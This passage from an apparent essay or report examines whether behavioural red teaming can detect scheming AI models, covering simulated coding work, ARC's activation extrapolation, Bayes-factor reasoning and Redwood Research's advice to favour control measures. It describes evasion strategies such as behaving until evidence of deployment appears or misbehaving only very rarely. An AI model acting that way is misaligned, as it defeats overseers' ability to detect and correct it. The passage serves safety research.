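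They also simulated coding work, in which a second model imitates the results of the agent's commands. When that model had the original records, the codebase and other aids, a judge mistook the simulated work for the real work 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. When the model lacked those aids, the judge made that mistake only 11.6% of the time.

This works well against the problem of poorly disguised tests, but it doesn't fully address the essay's argument. The conversations come from before the new model's release, and an older model wrote the earlier replies in them. A model that waits for evidence of later events would still have reason to behave. A realistic simulation also doesn't catch misbehaviour that occurs once in a million requests, unless the developer runs millions of simulations.

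Activation extrapolation could in principle estimate the risk of very rare misbehaviour. ARC suggests choosing a distribution of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might meet in use, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic action without having to find one. If this worked, a model couldn't avoid detection just by misbehaving rarely. But the tests so far involve single word fragments produced by very small models. The limited-parameter finetuning described earlier also doesn't need the trigger, but its developers haven't tested it on a model that was trying to avoid detection.

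The target of 20 also depends on the initial suspicion. If a developer thinks there is only a 2% chance that its model is scheming, a Bayes factor of 2 is enough to bring this down to 1%. People who disagree about the essay may be disagreeing about that starting figure. Combining several kinds of evidence could also help, since two independent results with Bayes factors of 5 would give a combined factor of 25. But two rounds of red teaming are not independent if the same strategy would defeat both.

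Redwood Research still recommends some behavioural red teaming, because it might catch a careless schemer. For a responsible developer in a hurry, Redwood suggests putting three times as much effort into other control measures as into this red teaming. Those measures limit the damage a model could do even if it is scheming. Redwood also notes that acting rarely is a poor strategy for a model with only a few chances to cause a catastrophe. In those cases, developers can concentrate their safeguards on the few actions that matter.
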